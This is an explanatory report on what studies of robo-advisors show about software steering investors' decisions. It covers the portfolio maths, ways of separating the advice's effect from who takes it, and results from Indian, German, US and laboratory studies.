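# What robo-advisor evidence shows about AI systems steering human decisions

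## What a robo-advisor does and how its influence is measured

A robo-advisor is software that recommends an investment portfolio based on a client's answers to questions or current holdings, and it may also buy and sell on the client's behalf. Firms began offering robo-advisors almost two decades ago, and they became popular after the 2008 financial crisis as a cheap alternative to human advisers. Most follow rules their designers fixed in advance rather than using language models. They are useful for studying how machines influence decisions because providers and brokers record what clients held before and after receiving advice.

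### From questionnaire to alert

A 35-year-old client with $15,000 to invest for retirement, for example, begins with an online questionnaire about her age, finances, goal and investment experience, when she will need the money, and how she feels about losses. Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect providers to collect this information before they recommend anything (Bianchi and Brière, 2021, *Robo-Advising*). The better questionnaires distinguish her willingness to take risk from her capacity to bear a loss, which depends on her finances. Wealthfront, a large US provider, measures both, according to the investment research firm Morningstar (2025), which assessed 16 US services.

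The software converts a client's questionnaire answers into a risk score, then assigns the score to one of a small number of risk levels. Fidelity Go has eight levels, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios twelve and Wealthfront twenty. Clients on the same level generally receive the same strategy, so the advice is less personal than a long questionnaire might suggest. The score is also noisy. Bianchi and Brière cite a 2010 test by Marinelli and Mazzoli, who gave 100 potential investors three different questionnaires that banks were using. Only 23% got a consistent risk profile on all three.

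Suppose the client scores as "moderate" and the service proposes 60% shares and 40% bonds, usually through exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and mostly track an index at low cost. She accepts, and the software buys $9,000 of shares and $6,000 of bonds, then monitors the mix. Many providers trade when a major asset class has drifted from its target by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. If her shares gain 25% and her bonds don't change in value, shares make up $11,250 of her $17,250, or 65.2%, which is past that threshold. The software then rebalances the portfolio by selling $900 of shares and buying bonds with the proceeds, which restores the 60/40 split. If the provider has no authority to trade, it sends her an alert and she has to act on it herself.

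Fidelity Go also sends clients text messages about their progress toward a goal and nudges to stay invested. Both Fidelity Go and Betterment prompt clients to retake the questionnaire at least once a year. Morningstar found a median robo-advisor fee of 0.25% of assets a year, or $37.50 on the client's $15,000, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

### The rule behind the portfolio

The 60/40 proposal has to come from somewhere, and the usual starting point is the mean-variance rule that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The rule is to choose the portfolio weights w that maximise

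**w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw**

Here w is the list of fractions of the portfolio in each asset, which add up to one, and w′ is the same list written as a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. μ is the list of expected returns, so w′μ is the portfolio's expected return. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with each asset's variance on the diagonal and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together in the other cells, so w′Σw is the portfolio's variance. Variance is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of returns, here over a year. γ is the client's risk aversion, which is estimated from the questionnaire. The higher γ is, the more expected return the client needs to accept a given variance.

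When the only choices are a share fund and cash, the rule sets the equity share, meaning the fraction of the portfolio in shares, to the fund's expected return above cash divided by γ times its variance. With an expected excess return of 5%, a volatility of 18% and a γ of 3, the equity share is 51%. A more cautious client with a γ of 6 gets 26%. If the provider lowers its forecast from 5% to 4%, the first client's equity share falls to 41%, even though nothing about the client has changed. Providers rarely publish these forecasts. Bianchi and Brière name Wealthfront as one of the few exceptions among the large US services.

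The covariance matrix determines how much diversification reduces a portfolio's risk. For example, a portfolio might hold equal amounts of several stocks, each with a volatility of 40%, and every pair might have a correlation of 0.3 (a correlation of 1 would mean that they move in lockstep, and 0 that their movements have no linear relation). With five stocks, the variance is 0.16 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 0.3) = 0.0704, and its square root, the volatility, is about 26.5%. With twenty stocks, the volatility is 23.2%. Adding more stocks cannot reduce it below 21.9%, because the risk that the stocks share does not cancel.

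Going from one stock to five therefore removes 13.5 points of volatility, while adding the next fifteen removes just over 3. The same advice can help some clients a great deal and others hardly at all. Economists found this pattern among users of a portfolio tool for Indian shares. An average effect over all clients doesn't show these differences.

Not every provider uses optimisation to build portfolios. A 2018 survey of 219 robo-advisors in 28 countries by Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke, summarised by Bianchi and Brière, put the share using Markowitz's method and its variants at 40%, ready-made portfolios from a fixed grid at 27% and constant weights at 14%. Partly because methods differ, the same client can get very different advice from different firms. Boreiko and Massarotti compared 53 robo-advisors in the United States and Germany in 2019 and found that the average recommended equity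 share for a "moderate" investor was 56%, with a range of 14% to 100%. For "conservative" investors, the range was 0 to 100%.

Robo-advice varies widely for a product sold as systematic, though human advice is hardly more uniform. A 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues covered about 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four Canadian institutions. The clients' own characteristics, including age, income and risk tolerance, explained 12% of the variation in how much risk they took. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. The measured influence of a robo-advisor therefore depends on what the client would otherwise have had, which might be a human adviser with their own habits or no advice at all.

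### Recommendation, delegation and hybrid services

Robo-advisors differ in who makes the trade. In a recommendation-only service, the software proposes a portfolio, and trades happen only if the client chooses to make them. Comparing the advice with the client's next trades therefore shows directly how far the client followed it.

Under full delegation, the client agrees once, and the software then chooses and trades investments without asking. The client can usually override it within limits. At E-Trade and Wells Fargo, for example, clients may move their portfolio one risk level up or down from the recommended one. The trades mostly reflect the software's settings. The client's own decisions are signing up, overriding the software, adding or withdrawing money, and leaving.

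A hybrid service adds human advisers to the automated portfolio, often for a higher fee or above a minimum balance. Vanguard gives clients with at least $50,000 access to a pool of certified planners. Morningstar described the hybrid as the norm by January 2025 and counted only one remaining robo-advisor with no human counsel. In August 2026, Shaw reported in *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* that Edward Jones, a US brokerage, was building its new digital service around its network of branch advisers. Hybrids make the software's influence harder to measure, because a client who stays invested may be responding to the software or to a reassuring phone call from an adviser. Greig and colleagues (2022) addressed this by studying a firm that assigned its human advisers to clients at random, so differences between clients of different advisers could only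 come from the advisers.

Some newer services again operate without human advisers. In January 2025, no provider in Morningstar's review expected to use AI to generate recommendations, because of the risk that it would invent facts or leak personal data. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the investing platform M1 had launched an AI financial adviser with no human advisers behind it, in a registered firm that advises on more than $1 billion.

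### The size of the industry

Hybrid services also make the industry's size hard to measure. Morningstar put US digital advice assets at between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024. That is roughly 2% of the $36.8 trillion held in the US retail market, which the consultancy Cerulli defines as investors with $100,000 to $5 million. The comparison is loose because many robo-advisor clients have less than $100,000.

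Worldwide estimates are much higher. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, cite a Statista estimate of close to $2 trillion in 2025. Differences in geography and definitions explain some of the gap. The consultancy Opimas argues in *Roboadvisors* that many totals are inflated because they include services with human advisers, such as Vanguard Personal Advisor. The US range is safer to use, though it also includes these hybrids. One firm, Wealthfront (2026), reported $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026, up 19% in a year, but this total includes cash accounts as well as managed portfolios.

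Either way, the industry is smaller than its promoters expected. In 2021, Bianchi and Brière collected forecasts that the industry's global assets would reach between $1.7 trillion and $4.6 trillion as early as 2022.

### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

The kind of influence a provider has matters when judging it. One kind is steering, which means moving a person's choice toward a particular option, whether or not that option is good for them. Ally Invest steers new clients by placing them by default in a portfolio with 30% in cash and no advisory fee. The alternative holds 2% in cash and costs 0.30% a year. Clients can switch, but many people leave defaults alone, so the default is likely to affect how much cash they hold even if nobody gives them a reason to hold it.

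Persuasion works through reasons that the person can examine and reject. For example, a service might write to a client whose whole account is in one company's stock. It might show her that holding twenty stocks would reduce volatility from 40% to about 23%, explain the assumptions, and leave the decision to her.

Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, a provider manipulates a client if it recommends its own fund to earn a higher fee but tells the client it chose the fund through a neutral ranking. Steering can be manipulative even if it makes the client richer, as when a service invents a loss figure to frighten a gambler into a sensible index fund.

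Account records are good evidence of steering because they show where the money went. But they seldom show what the client understood or what the provider intended, and without knowing this it is hard to tell persuasion from manipulation.

### Separating the advice from the people who take it

Even simple steering is hard to measure. Comparing people who use a robo-advisor with people who do not is misleading because users choose to sign up. They may be younger, more interested in investing or better paid, and any of these could explain a difference in their portfolios. Lambrecht and colleagues point out that, because of this selection bias, many field studies of robo-advice offer only correlations.

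Suppose clients who joined a robo-advisor held 40% of their portfolios in stocks before joining and 60% a year later, while people who did not join went from 35% to 45% over the same year. Comparing the two groups at the end of the year gives an apparent effect of 15 percentage points, but 5 of those points were there before anyone joined. Comparing users before and after they joined removes such fixed differences and gives 20 points. However, that figure also includes the effects of everything else that happened that year, such as a rising stock market, which increases the percentage held in stocks for anyone who does not rebalance.

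Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users, which here gives 20 minus 10, or 10 points. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of events that affect both equally. It relies on the assumption that, without the robo-advisor, users would have changed as much as non-users did. The assumption fails if people sign up just when they have come into money or decided to take investing seriously, since they would have bought more shares anyway.

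Researchers have looked for better comparison groups. In a French employee savings plan, Bianchi and Brière compared employees who signed up for a robo-advisor with others who had shown interest but not signed up. These "robo-curious" employees resemble the users more closely than the average non-user does, although they still had some reason for not signing up. Reher and Sokolinski studied a major US robo-advisor that cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500, which let people with modest savings join for a reason unrelated to their temperament. The share of participants with wealth between $1,000 and $42,000 rose by 59%, but participation by households with less than $1,000 did not increase, so the study provides little evidence about the poorest savers.

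Random assignment avoids this problem. Apart from the advice, the groups differ only by chance, and in large groups those differences mostly even out. Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions for a ten-week investment task with an initial £50 of experimental wealth. Some invested alone. Some received recommendations from a rule-based algorithm that the researchers had calibrated to their risk preferences. For the rest, the algorithm's choice was the default, which they could override. Almost 80% of those invited took part in each condition, so there is little sign that the offer of advice affected who took part.

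This design separates the effect of advice from the effect of carrying it out, which field data from a single provider rarely allow. In the last round, about 38% of the people investing alone had all their money in cash, compared with around 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose recommendations were carried out by default. Advice alone therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the difference, and automatic execution for about another 25. The subtraction is valid because it compares everyone assigned to each condition. Comparing only the people who followed the algorithm would reintroduce selection bias, because they chose to follow it.

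The experiment's weakness is that it differs from investing through a real brokerage account. The assets were hypothetical, and the researchers set the odds themselves, which guaranteed that following the algorithm was the best decision. A commercial provider has to estimate expected returns (μ) and covariances (Σ) from past data and can get them wrong.

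## How one-click advice changed diversification, trading and investing biases

In July 2015 a large Indian brokerage gave its clients a free portfolio optimizer that proposed a new mix of shares and could place all the necessary orders in one click. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) tracked clients' actual holdings and trades before and after the clients used the tool. Clients with only a few stocks diversified, while those with many stocks mostly just traded more. Several investing biases also weakened, though it is less clear why.

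### The tool and its users

The tool, Portfolio Optimizer, is rule-based software that applies Markowitz's method to individual stocks. It loads the holdings from the client's account and can add up to 15 heavily traded Indian stocks, which the brokerage picks without a strict rule. From three years of daily prices, it estimates how volatile the stocks are and how closely they move together. It then finds the portfolio weights with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is expected return above the riskless rate divided by volatility. Clients can ask for a particular risk or return instead, but do so in fewer than 5% of cases.

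The client sees a chart of the best available combinations of risk and return, with the current and proposed portfolios marked on it. One click sends all the orders in a batch, and the client does not have to add money. Because the client approves each batch but not each trade, the tool falls between a recommendation-only service and full delegation.

In their 2018 working paper of the same name, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi identify two weaknesses in the advice. The tool uses three years of prices, which may give unstable estimates, and they expect it to put too much weight on stocks that have recently done well.

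About 265,500 clients traded at least once during the study, and 11,265 of them, or 4%, used the optimizer. The median user used it only once. Users and non-users were similar in sex and in how long they had held their accounts, but users had more money invested, an average of 1.1 million rupees compared with 434,000, and traded about 50% more. Comparing the two groups directly would partly measure these differences in wealth and enthusiasm for trading, so the researchers compared each user's month before first using the optimizer with the month after.

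### Effects by number of stocks held

The median user started with 12 stocks, and the number held rose by only 0.16 on average across all users. Clients who started with one or two stocks roughly doubled their number. The increase was smaller for those with three to ten, and clients with more than ten ended up with slightly fewer. According to D'Acunto and colleagues, the number fell for this last group because the optimizer cannot sell short (bet that a stock's price will fall), so it gives zero weight to stocks it would otherwise bet against.

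More than half of the clients who most needed to diversify, those with one or two stocks, held the same number of stocks a month later. About 38% held more and 5% held fewer. Some of those who kept the same number may have changed the proportions instead.

Volatility fell by about 2 percentage points a year relative to the market's, and it fell most for clients with one or two stocks. In an undated presentation, D'Acunto and colleagues report that risk fell by more than 50% for the least diversified clients. That figure probably refers only to volatility above the market's. With stocks like those in the earlier example, going from two to four lowers total volatility by about one-seventh, from 32% to 28%. But the volatility that diversification can remove, which is the part above about 22%, falls from about 10 points to 6, much closer to half.

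The average portfolio also did 0.5 percentage points better relative to the market in the month after first use than in the month before, and the gain went to clients who had held few stocks. This result is harder to interpret because diversification lowers risk but does not by itself raise expected returns, and a single month's return is noisy. The tool's tilt toward recent winners may have helped during these months.

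Clients who were already diversified paid for extra trading, but their performance did not improve. Monthly trading fees rose by an average of 155 rupees, or about 15%, and the increase was statistically significant only for clients with many stocks. That is roughly 0.17% of the average user's portfolio a year. Li An, a finance researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (2018) that the Sharpe ratio after fees is the right test of whether clients benefited. Clients in every group also checked their accounts more often, logging in on 0.85 more days a month from a base of about 10.

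### Three investing biases

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. D'Acunto and colleagues measured it as

**proportion of gains realised − proportion of losses realised**

The first term is the share of winning positions that a client sold, and the second is the share of losing positions sold. For example, a client with ten winners and ten losers who sells four winners and two losers has realised 40% of the gains and 20% of the losses, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the Indian data the gap was only about 2 points, partly because the calculation included days on which clients made no trades. After clients used the optimizer, the gap fell by 0.6 points, or about 30%.

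Trend chasing is the tendency to buy stocks after a run of price rises, in the belief that the rises will continue. The measure here is the number of days, out of the five business days before a purchase, on which the stock's price rose. Before clients used the tool, the average was 2.45 days, slightly less than half, so the average client was not chasing trends to begin with. The average then fell by 0.03 days, or about 1%, a change that is statistically clear but has little practical importance.

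The rank effect is the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio while ignoring the stocks in between. Researchers measured it for top performers by subtracting the share of middling stocks that clients sold from the share of top performers they sold, and did the same for the worst performers. The excess selling of top performers fell by 5.7 percentage points, about 26% of its starting level. Clients had shown little tendency to sell their worst performers, and this did not measurably change.

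The disposition effect fell most often among clients who had shown it most strongly. Among clients who had the bias beforehand, it fell for about 60% of the quarter with the mildest bias and almost 85% of the quarter with the strongest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because people selected for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme one the next time, whether or not they have used a new tool.

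### Clients who answered the phone and clients who did not

Clients may have used the optimizer because they had already decided to change how they invested, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the brokerage's phone records. On certain days, human advisers called clients to promote the tool and help them use it for the first time. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers compared clients who answered and used the optimizer during the call with clients whom advisers tried to reach on the same day but who did not pick up.

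| Outcome | Change after first use | Change relative to missed clients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks | +0.16 | +0.34 (not significant) |
| Monthly volatility above the market's | −0.6 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Monthly portfolio return relative to the market | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Monthly trading fees | +155 rupees | +319 rupees (weak evidence) |
| Days with a login per month | +0.85 | +1.01 |
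| Disposition effect | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Trend chasing, days out of five | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Rank effect, best performers | −5.7 points | −5.8 points |

The reductions in bias also appear in this comparison, and the number of stocks again rose for treated clients who had held few and fell for those who had held more than ten. But the fall in volatility, the main expected benefit of diversification, disappears, though with only 509 clients the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. The estimated gain in returns, 3.1 percentage points in one month, is suspicious because it is six times the before-and-after estimate and far more than better diversification could plausibly produce.

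The phone records also leave important differences uncontrolled. An pointed out that some people do not answer because they do not want to hear their broker's advice. A bigger problem is that clients counted as treated only if they both answered and used the optimizer. Suppose 100 clients answer and 20 agree to try it. Those 20 may already have been eager to reorganise their portfolios. The clients who missed the call probably include a similar proportion of eager people, but the authors could not identify them, so they compared the 20 with a mostly uninterested group. They also excluded clients who missed the call but used the optimizer within the next 30 days, which removed some of the keenest. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would avoid this second problem, although the many people who declined would dilute any effect.

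The treated clients had also just spoken to a human adviser. The authors reply that advisers call clients regularly anyway, so clients who respond to human advice would have changed their behaviour earlier. That partly addresses the concern, but this call included a pitch for diversification software and help using it. Their presentation also shows that clients spent more time on the phone with advisers after adopting the tool. The measured effect therefore probably combines the software with the human attention that came with it.

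### Learning or better trades from the software

The biases could have fallen because clients learned to sell losing stocks, or because the optimizer placed unbiased trades while clients' habits stayed the same. The optimizer doesn't take into account what a client paid for a stock, so it isn't designed to hold on to losers. If the client with ten winners and ten losers accepts a batch of trades that sells three of each, the measured disposition effect is zero that day even if the client has learned nothing.

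The published measures cannot separate these explanations because they pool the optimizer's trades with those that clients chose themselves. Removing the batch orders and measuring the biases in the remaining trades would separate them. D'Acunto and colleagues also note that learning should make the biases keep shrinking over time, but their data covered too short a period to test this.

Learning is the less likely explanation for most of the effect. The median client used the tool once, and its lesson covered risk and return but not selling losers. An found it hard to see why a single recommendation about diversification would change the disposition effect, which leading theories attribute to people's preferences about gains and losses. If clients dislike selling at a loss, a chart of efficient portfolios gives them no reason to feel differently. An also suggested that the rise in logins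 and trading might reflect excitement about a new tool, which could wear off.

Clients traded more after using the optimizer, yet the bias shrank. It could have grown if they had brought their old habits to the extra trades. This counts against a purely mechanical explanation, but it is weak evidence of learning because the bias could also have shrunk if enough of the extra orders came from the software.

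### Laboratory experiments without automatic trading

Laboratory experiments show that advice can reduce the disposition effect even when people place every trade themselves. Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, ran one in December 2019 with 195 participants, mostly students, at a university in Germany. Participants traded six artificial assets over ten rounds, and their earnings depended on how well they did. Every round, each asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants did not know which asset had which chance. An asset that had risen more often was more likely to have a high chance of rising, so the best strategy was to hold the highest-priced asset and sell the rest.

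Half the participants could ask a robo-advisor called Charles for help. Charles was a simple chatbot with an avatar, built on Microsoft's Bot Framework before ChatGPT was released. It always recommended that best strategy but could not trade. Of the 97 people with access, 77 asked for advice at least once.

The average disposition effect was 0.06 without the advisor and −0.07 with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative score means that people realised a larger share of their losses than of their gains. Most of the change came from losing assets. Participants with the advisor realised 23% of their losses, compared with 14% in the other group. They also realised fewer of their gains, 16% compared with 20%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Back and colleagues think people hold on to losing assets to avoid admitting a bad purchase, and that an outside recommendation makes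 the admission easier.

The advice still left most of the bias in place. Someone who always followed the best strategy would have scored about −0.45, and the advisor moved participants only about a quarter of the way to that score. The experiment also doesn't show that participants learned, because the advisor, Charles, was available in every round. To test learning, researchers would have to remove the advisor and see whether people kept selling their losers. They would also have to account for the artificial prices, which made past losses a much better reason to sell than they usually are in a real stock market.

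A second line of experiments examined how people get the advice. In May 2020, the same researchers gave 259 people identical recommendations, either from Charles or from a plain button. Of the 130 people with Charles, 41 never asked for advice, compared with 15 of the 129 with the button. The disposition effect was still almost the same in the two groups. The researchers found signs that people who asked for advice gave it somewhat more weight when the advisor seemed social, which may have offset the fewer requests.

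Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, reported a redesigned experiment that varied the advisor's social features and whether people had to ask for advice. When they had to ask, a humanlike advisor led to fewer requests and a stronger disposition effect than a plain one. When the advice arrived automatically, the difference in bias disappeared. The researchers think that asking something humanlike for help makes people feel less independent. In the 2020 version, typing a message also took more effort than pressing a button, although the researchers doubted that this mattered because people sent Charles plenty of other messages. Either way, a small obstacle to getting advice can matter as much as one to acting on it.

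### Unbiased advice that customers had to carry out themselves

*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) examines a case in which investors were offered good advice without one-click trading. In 2009 a large German brokerage offered free advice for a limited period to about 8,000 active customers, chosen at random from several hundred thousand. It emailed them all and phoned those who did not respond. The advice came from a commercial portfolio optimizer that did not favour products with high commissions.

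About 5%, or roughly 400 people, accepted. They were more likely to be male, and tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated. Customers whose investments had done badly, and who therefore had more to gain, were less likely to accept.

In *Good Financial Advice*, a 2011 report on the experiment, Bhattacharya, Hackethal, Kaesler, Loos and Meyer write that most customers who accepted the offer of advice did not follow it at all. More than a third acted against it, buying securities the optimizer had not recommended and selling ones it had recommended keeping. The advice was sound. Following it fully would have cut the average share of German stocks from 52% to 31% and spread the money across more types of asset. Customers who followed it did end up with more efficient portfolios, but the average customer who accepted the offer gained little.

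To follow the recommendations, customers would have had to replace 75% of their portfolios on average. The researchers suggest that the full list may have been too complicated or cumbersome, and they propose making it easier to implement. Still, these customers had been turning over 70% of their portfolios every year before the offer, so they were used to placing orders.

### Whether easy execution matters more than good advice

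Together, the Indian and German results suggest that easy execution changes behaviour more than good advice does. German customers did little with the sound recommendations they received, while Indian clients, who could carry out the advice with one click, changed their portfolios. In a May 2018 presentation, D'Acunto and colleagues called simplified execution "critical to uptake". But neither study varied how easy the trades were while keeping the advice the same. The studies also covered different countries, years and clients, and many of the Indian clients had an adviser on the phone.

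The button did not attract an unusually large number of people. About 4% of active Indian clients used the optimizer during 19 months of marketing, while about 5% of the Germans accepted their offer. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the Germans received a personal invitation and many of the Indians may not have noticed their offer, but they provide no evidence that one-click trading overcame people's reluctance to seek advice.

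Inconvenience also cannot explain why the Germans who traded against the advice did so, since they were already going to the trouble of placing orders. They may have distrusted the recommendations or preferred their own ideas, and making the recommended trades easier to place would not have changed that.

The randomised experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues is a better test because it varied execution separately from advice. Both advice groups received the same recommendations for a given level of risk tolerance.

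| Outcome | Investing alone | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Hedged correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in the dominated asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss from poor choices, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Automatic execution mattered most for rebalancing, a weekly task. Advice raised the share of correct rebalancing by 21 percentage points, and executing it automatically added another 50. The pattern was similar but less extreme for hedging, which here meant holding equal amounts of two risky assets so that one gained when the other lost.

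Automatic execution added little to advice in helping people avoid a bad product. One of the four assets was dominated, meaning that an available alternative paid more in every possible outcome. It paid back 120%, 120% or 36% of the money invested, depending on chance, while a mix of the other three would have paid 123%, 123% or 42%. People could easily miss this, because the asset beat each of the others individually in two of the three outcomes. Advice reduced the money in it from 14% to 6% of balances. Once people had been warned off the asset, avoiding it took no further effort, and automatic execution removed only about one more percentage point.

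The last row of the table combines all these mistakes. It measures each participant's loss as the difference between the guaranteed sum they would have valued as much as the best available choices and the sum they would have valued as much as their actual choices. Advice alone cut the average loss by £4.63, and default execution cut it by a further £2.82. About 62% of the total improvement came from advice that people still had to carry out themselves.

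This division measures how much execution adds to good recommendations. The experiment cannot show how many people would have let poor ones go through, because no group had a bad portfolio as its default.

Default execution is also more powerful than one-click execution. If a participant did nothing, the recommended trades went ahead, whereas an Indian client who did nothing kept the old portfolio. In the tenth week, only 56% of participants with the default visited the investment platform, but the other 44% still received that week's recommended portfolio. If they had needed to press a button, they would have received it only if that need had brought them back to the platform.

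## What changed when investors handed over the whole portfolio

Clients who let a robo-advisor choose and trade for them soon held portfolios much closer to the provider's idea of a good one. They had more money in index funds and foreign assets and relied less on single investments. Field studies at Vanguard, Wealthfront and a German bank found broadly similar changes. How much better off the clients were is less certain, because the estimates depend on fees, on assumptions about returns and on what the clients would otherwise have done. All three services were rule-based, and most of the data come from 2014 to 2017.

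### What the client no longer decides

An investor who runs her own portfolio has to choose funds, decide when to buy and sell, and restore the mix after prices move. She can put off any of these decisions, and habits such as holding on to losing stocks can affect the result each time. If she delegates the whole portfolio, she makes one decision at the start instead.

Vanguard's hybrid service, Personal Advisor Services, uses software to place each client on one of five glide paths based on her risk tolerance and time horizon. A glide path is a schedule for changing a portfolio's risk as the goal gets closer. The client receives a proposed portfolio, a cash-flow forecast and an estimate of her chance of reaching her goals, and a human adviser explains the plan. If she accepts, the software makes the trades. It then checks the portfolio every quarter and trades again if the mix has moved well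 away from its target.

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, found that every Vanguard client who enrolled got the recommended portfolio. In the 2009 German experiment, by contrast, most customers who accepted free advice never acted on it. Vanguard's clients were not necessarily keener on advice, since only 39% of those who began enrolling signed up. Anyone who disliked the plan had to refuse it before joining. After that, they could not avoid it just by failing to place the orders.

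### Vanguard clients became more alike

Rossi and Utkus studied 55,202 people who had run their own Vanguard accounts, joined the service between January 2015 and December 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Their average age was 64 and their median account held about $408,000. They were not naive stock pickers. Before joining, they had 73% of their money in mutual funds and only 4% in individual stocks. (Utkus worked at Vanguard as a researcher until August 2020.)

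| Average client | Month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Annual fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The average equity share barely moved, but individual portfolios changed a lot. A year before joining, the middle 80% of clients had equity shares between 25% and 100%. Afterwards the range was 40% to 85%, so the software must have bought shares for many cautious clients and sold them for many aggressive ones.

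The fall in cash overstates the change from clients' usual holdings, because some clients sold investments and built up cash in the months before they joined. To avoid this problem when estimating performance, Rossi and Utkus compared portfolios six months before joining with portfolios six months after.

The researchers estimated expected returns from how closely each investment moved with the world stock market, rather than from the returns clients actually earned, which over a few months would mostly reflect luck. By this measure, the average expected return above the riskless rate fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03% a year, while volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. The average improvement is smaller, about 11%, when each client's new portfolio is compared with their old one.

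Most of the benefit went to clients with the least efficient portfolios. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.31 at the 5th percentile, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 at the 95th. Rossi and Utkus used machine learning to test which of 14 characteristics best predicted a client's improvement. The percentage of the portfolio in stocks before joining accounted for 78% of the method's predictive power. Clients with no stocks gained about 0.3 in Sharpe ratio. The gain shrank quickly as the percentage in stocks approached 10%, and above 40% the percentage made little difference.

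This pattern comes partly from the Sharpe ratio. Mixing a share fund with cash reduces expected return and volatility in the same proportion, so the ratio does not change. Someone with half her money in cash can therefore look as efficient as someone with no cash, but someone with no shares scores close to zero. Some of these clients may have had a good reason to avoid shares, such as planning to buy a house the following year, but the ratio does not reflect such reasons.

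Fund fees fell by more than half, but clients also began paying Vanguard an advisory fee of 0.30% on assets below $5 million. Total annual costs therefore rose from 0.23% to 0.40%, or from about $940 to $1,630 on the median account of $408,000. The return estimates are based on market exposure, so they leave out these costs. In a rough calculation, average expected return divided by average volatility rises from 0.35 to 0.39 before fees but from 0.32 to 0.34 after fees, so only about a third of the improvement remains.

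The advisory fee also buys financial planning, access to a human adviser and some free time. Clients eventually spent about 30 minutes less a month on Vanguard's website. Rossi and Utkus value this time at roughly $450 a year, using an hourly wage of $72. Their estimate assumes the clients were still working, although half of them were 65 or older.

### German clients and the accounts they still ran

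*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed customers of a German online bank that launched a robo-advisor in 2014. Of the 11,145 people who had used it by October 2017, 4,488 were already customers, so the researchers could compare their investments before and after they started using it.

The German tool left more to the client than Vanguard's did. The client stated an amount, a time horizon and an acceptable level of risk, and the software proposed a mix of assets. For someone investing €5,000 for at least five years, it proposed 50% shares at the middle risk level and 75% at the highest. The client then had to choose between exchange-traded funds, actively managed funds or a combination, with none preselected. The software then proposed specific funds, ranked from cheapest to most expensive, and the client could replace any of them.

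Many customers also kept investments that they managed themselves, so Loos and colleagues could test whether using the robo-advisor changed how people invested on their own. The table gives the changes in percentage points, after controlling for fixed differences between clients and market-wide changes in each month.

| Outcome | Average before joining | Change in whole portfolio | Change in investments outside the robo-advisor |
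|---|---|---|---|
| Risky share (mostly equities) | 44.6% | +9.5 | +2.1 |
| Concentration | 20.3% | −11.7 | −1.4 |
| German share of equities | 35.4% | −10.1 | +1.0 |
| Index funds | 11.6% | +20.6 | +1.3 |
| Monthly turnover | 5.6% | +1.9 | +1.0 |

Concentration is the sum of the squared portfolio weights, so a portfolio of one stock scores 100% and one of twenty equal holdings scores 5%. The researchers count each fund as fifty equal holdings. The share of equities invested in German stocks measures home bias, the tendency to hold too much of one's own country's stock market.

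Clients who had previously invested alone changed most. Their risky share rose by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for clients who had used a human adviser, and their index-fund share rose by 21.2 points, compared with 4.7. Loos and colleagues also list lower investment fees among the benefits, but they don't estimate the saving or measure the cost of the extra trading.

In the money they kept outside the robo-advisor, clients took slightly more risk, diversified a little more and bought a few more index funds. These changes are what one would expect if clients had learned from the recommendations, but they were small. Index fund holdings rose about one-sixteenth as much there as in the whole portfolio. Home bias increased, although learning should have reduced it.

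Moving money between accounts could explain some of these changes, even if clients learned nothing. If a client sold foreign funds in her own account to pay for the robo-portfolio, German shares would make up more of what was left, even though her views had not changed. Either way, most of the improvement came from the money in the robo-advisor, and clients applied few of its principles to the money they still managed themselves.

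### Who joined when Wealthfront cut its minimum

The Vanguard and German comparisons covered people who already had investments. *Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) examined what happened when a fully automated service opened to people with less money. On July 7, 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. The data cover 9,702 clients who made deposits between December 2014 and February 2016.

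They defined the middle class as people with liquid assets of $1,000 to $42,000, the second and third fifths of the US distribution. This group made up 15% of existing clients and 30% of those who joined after the cut, a rise of about 107% before rounding. (Earlier accounts of the study gave 59%.)

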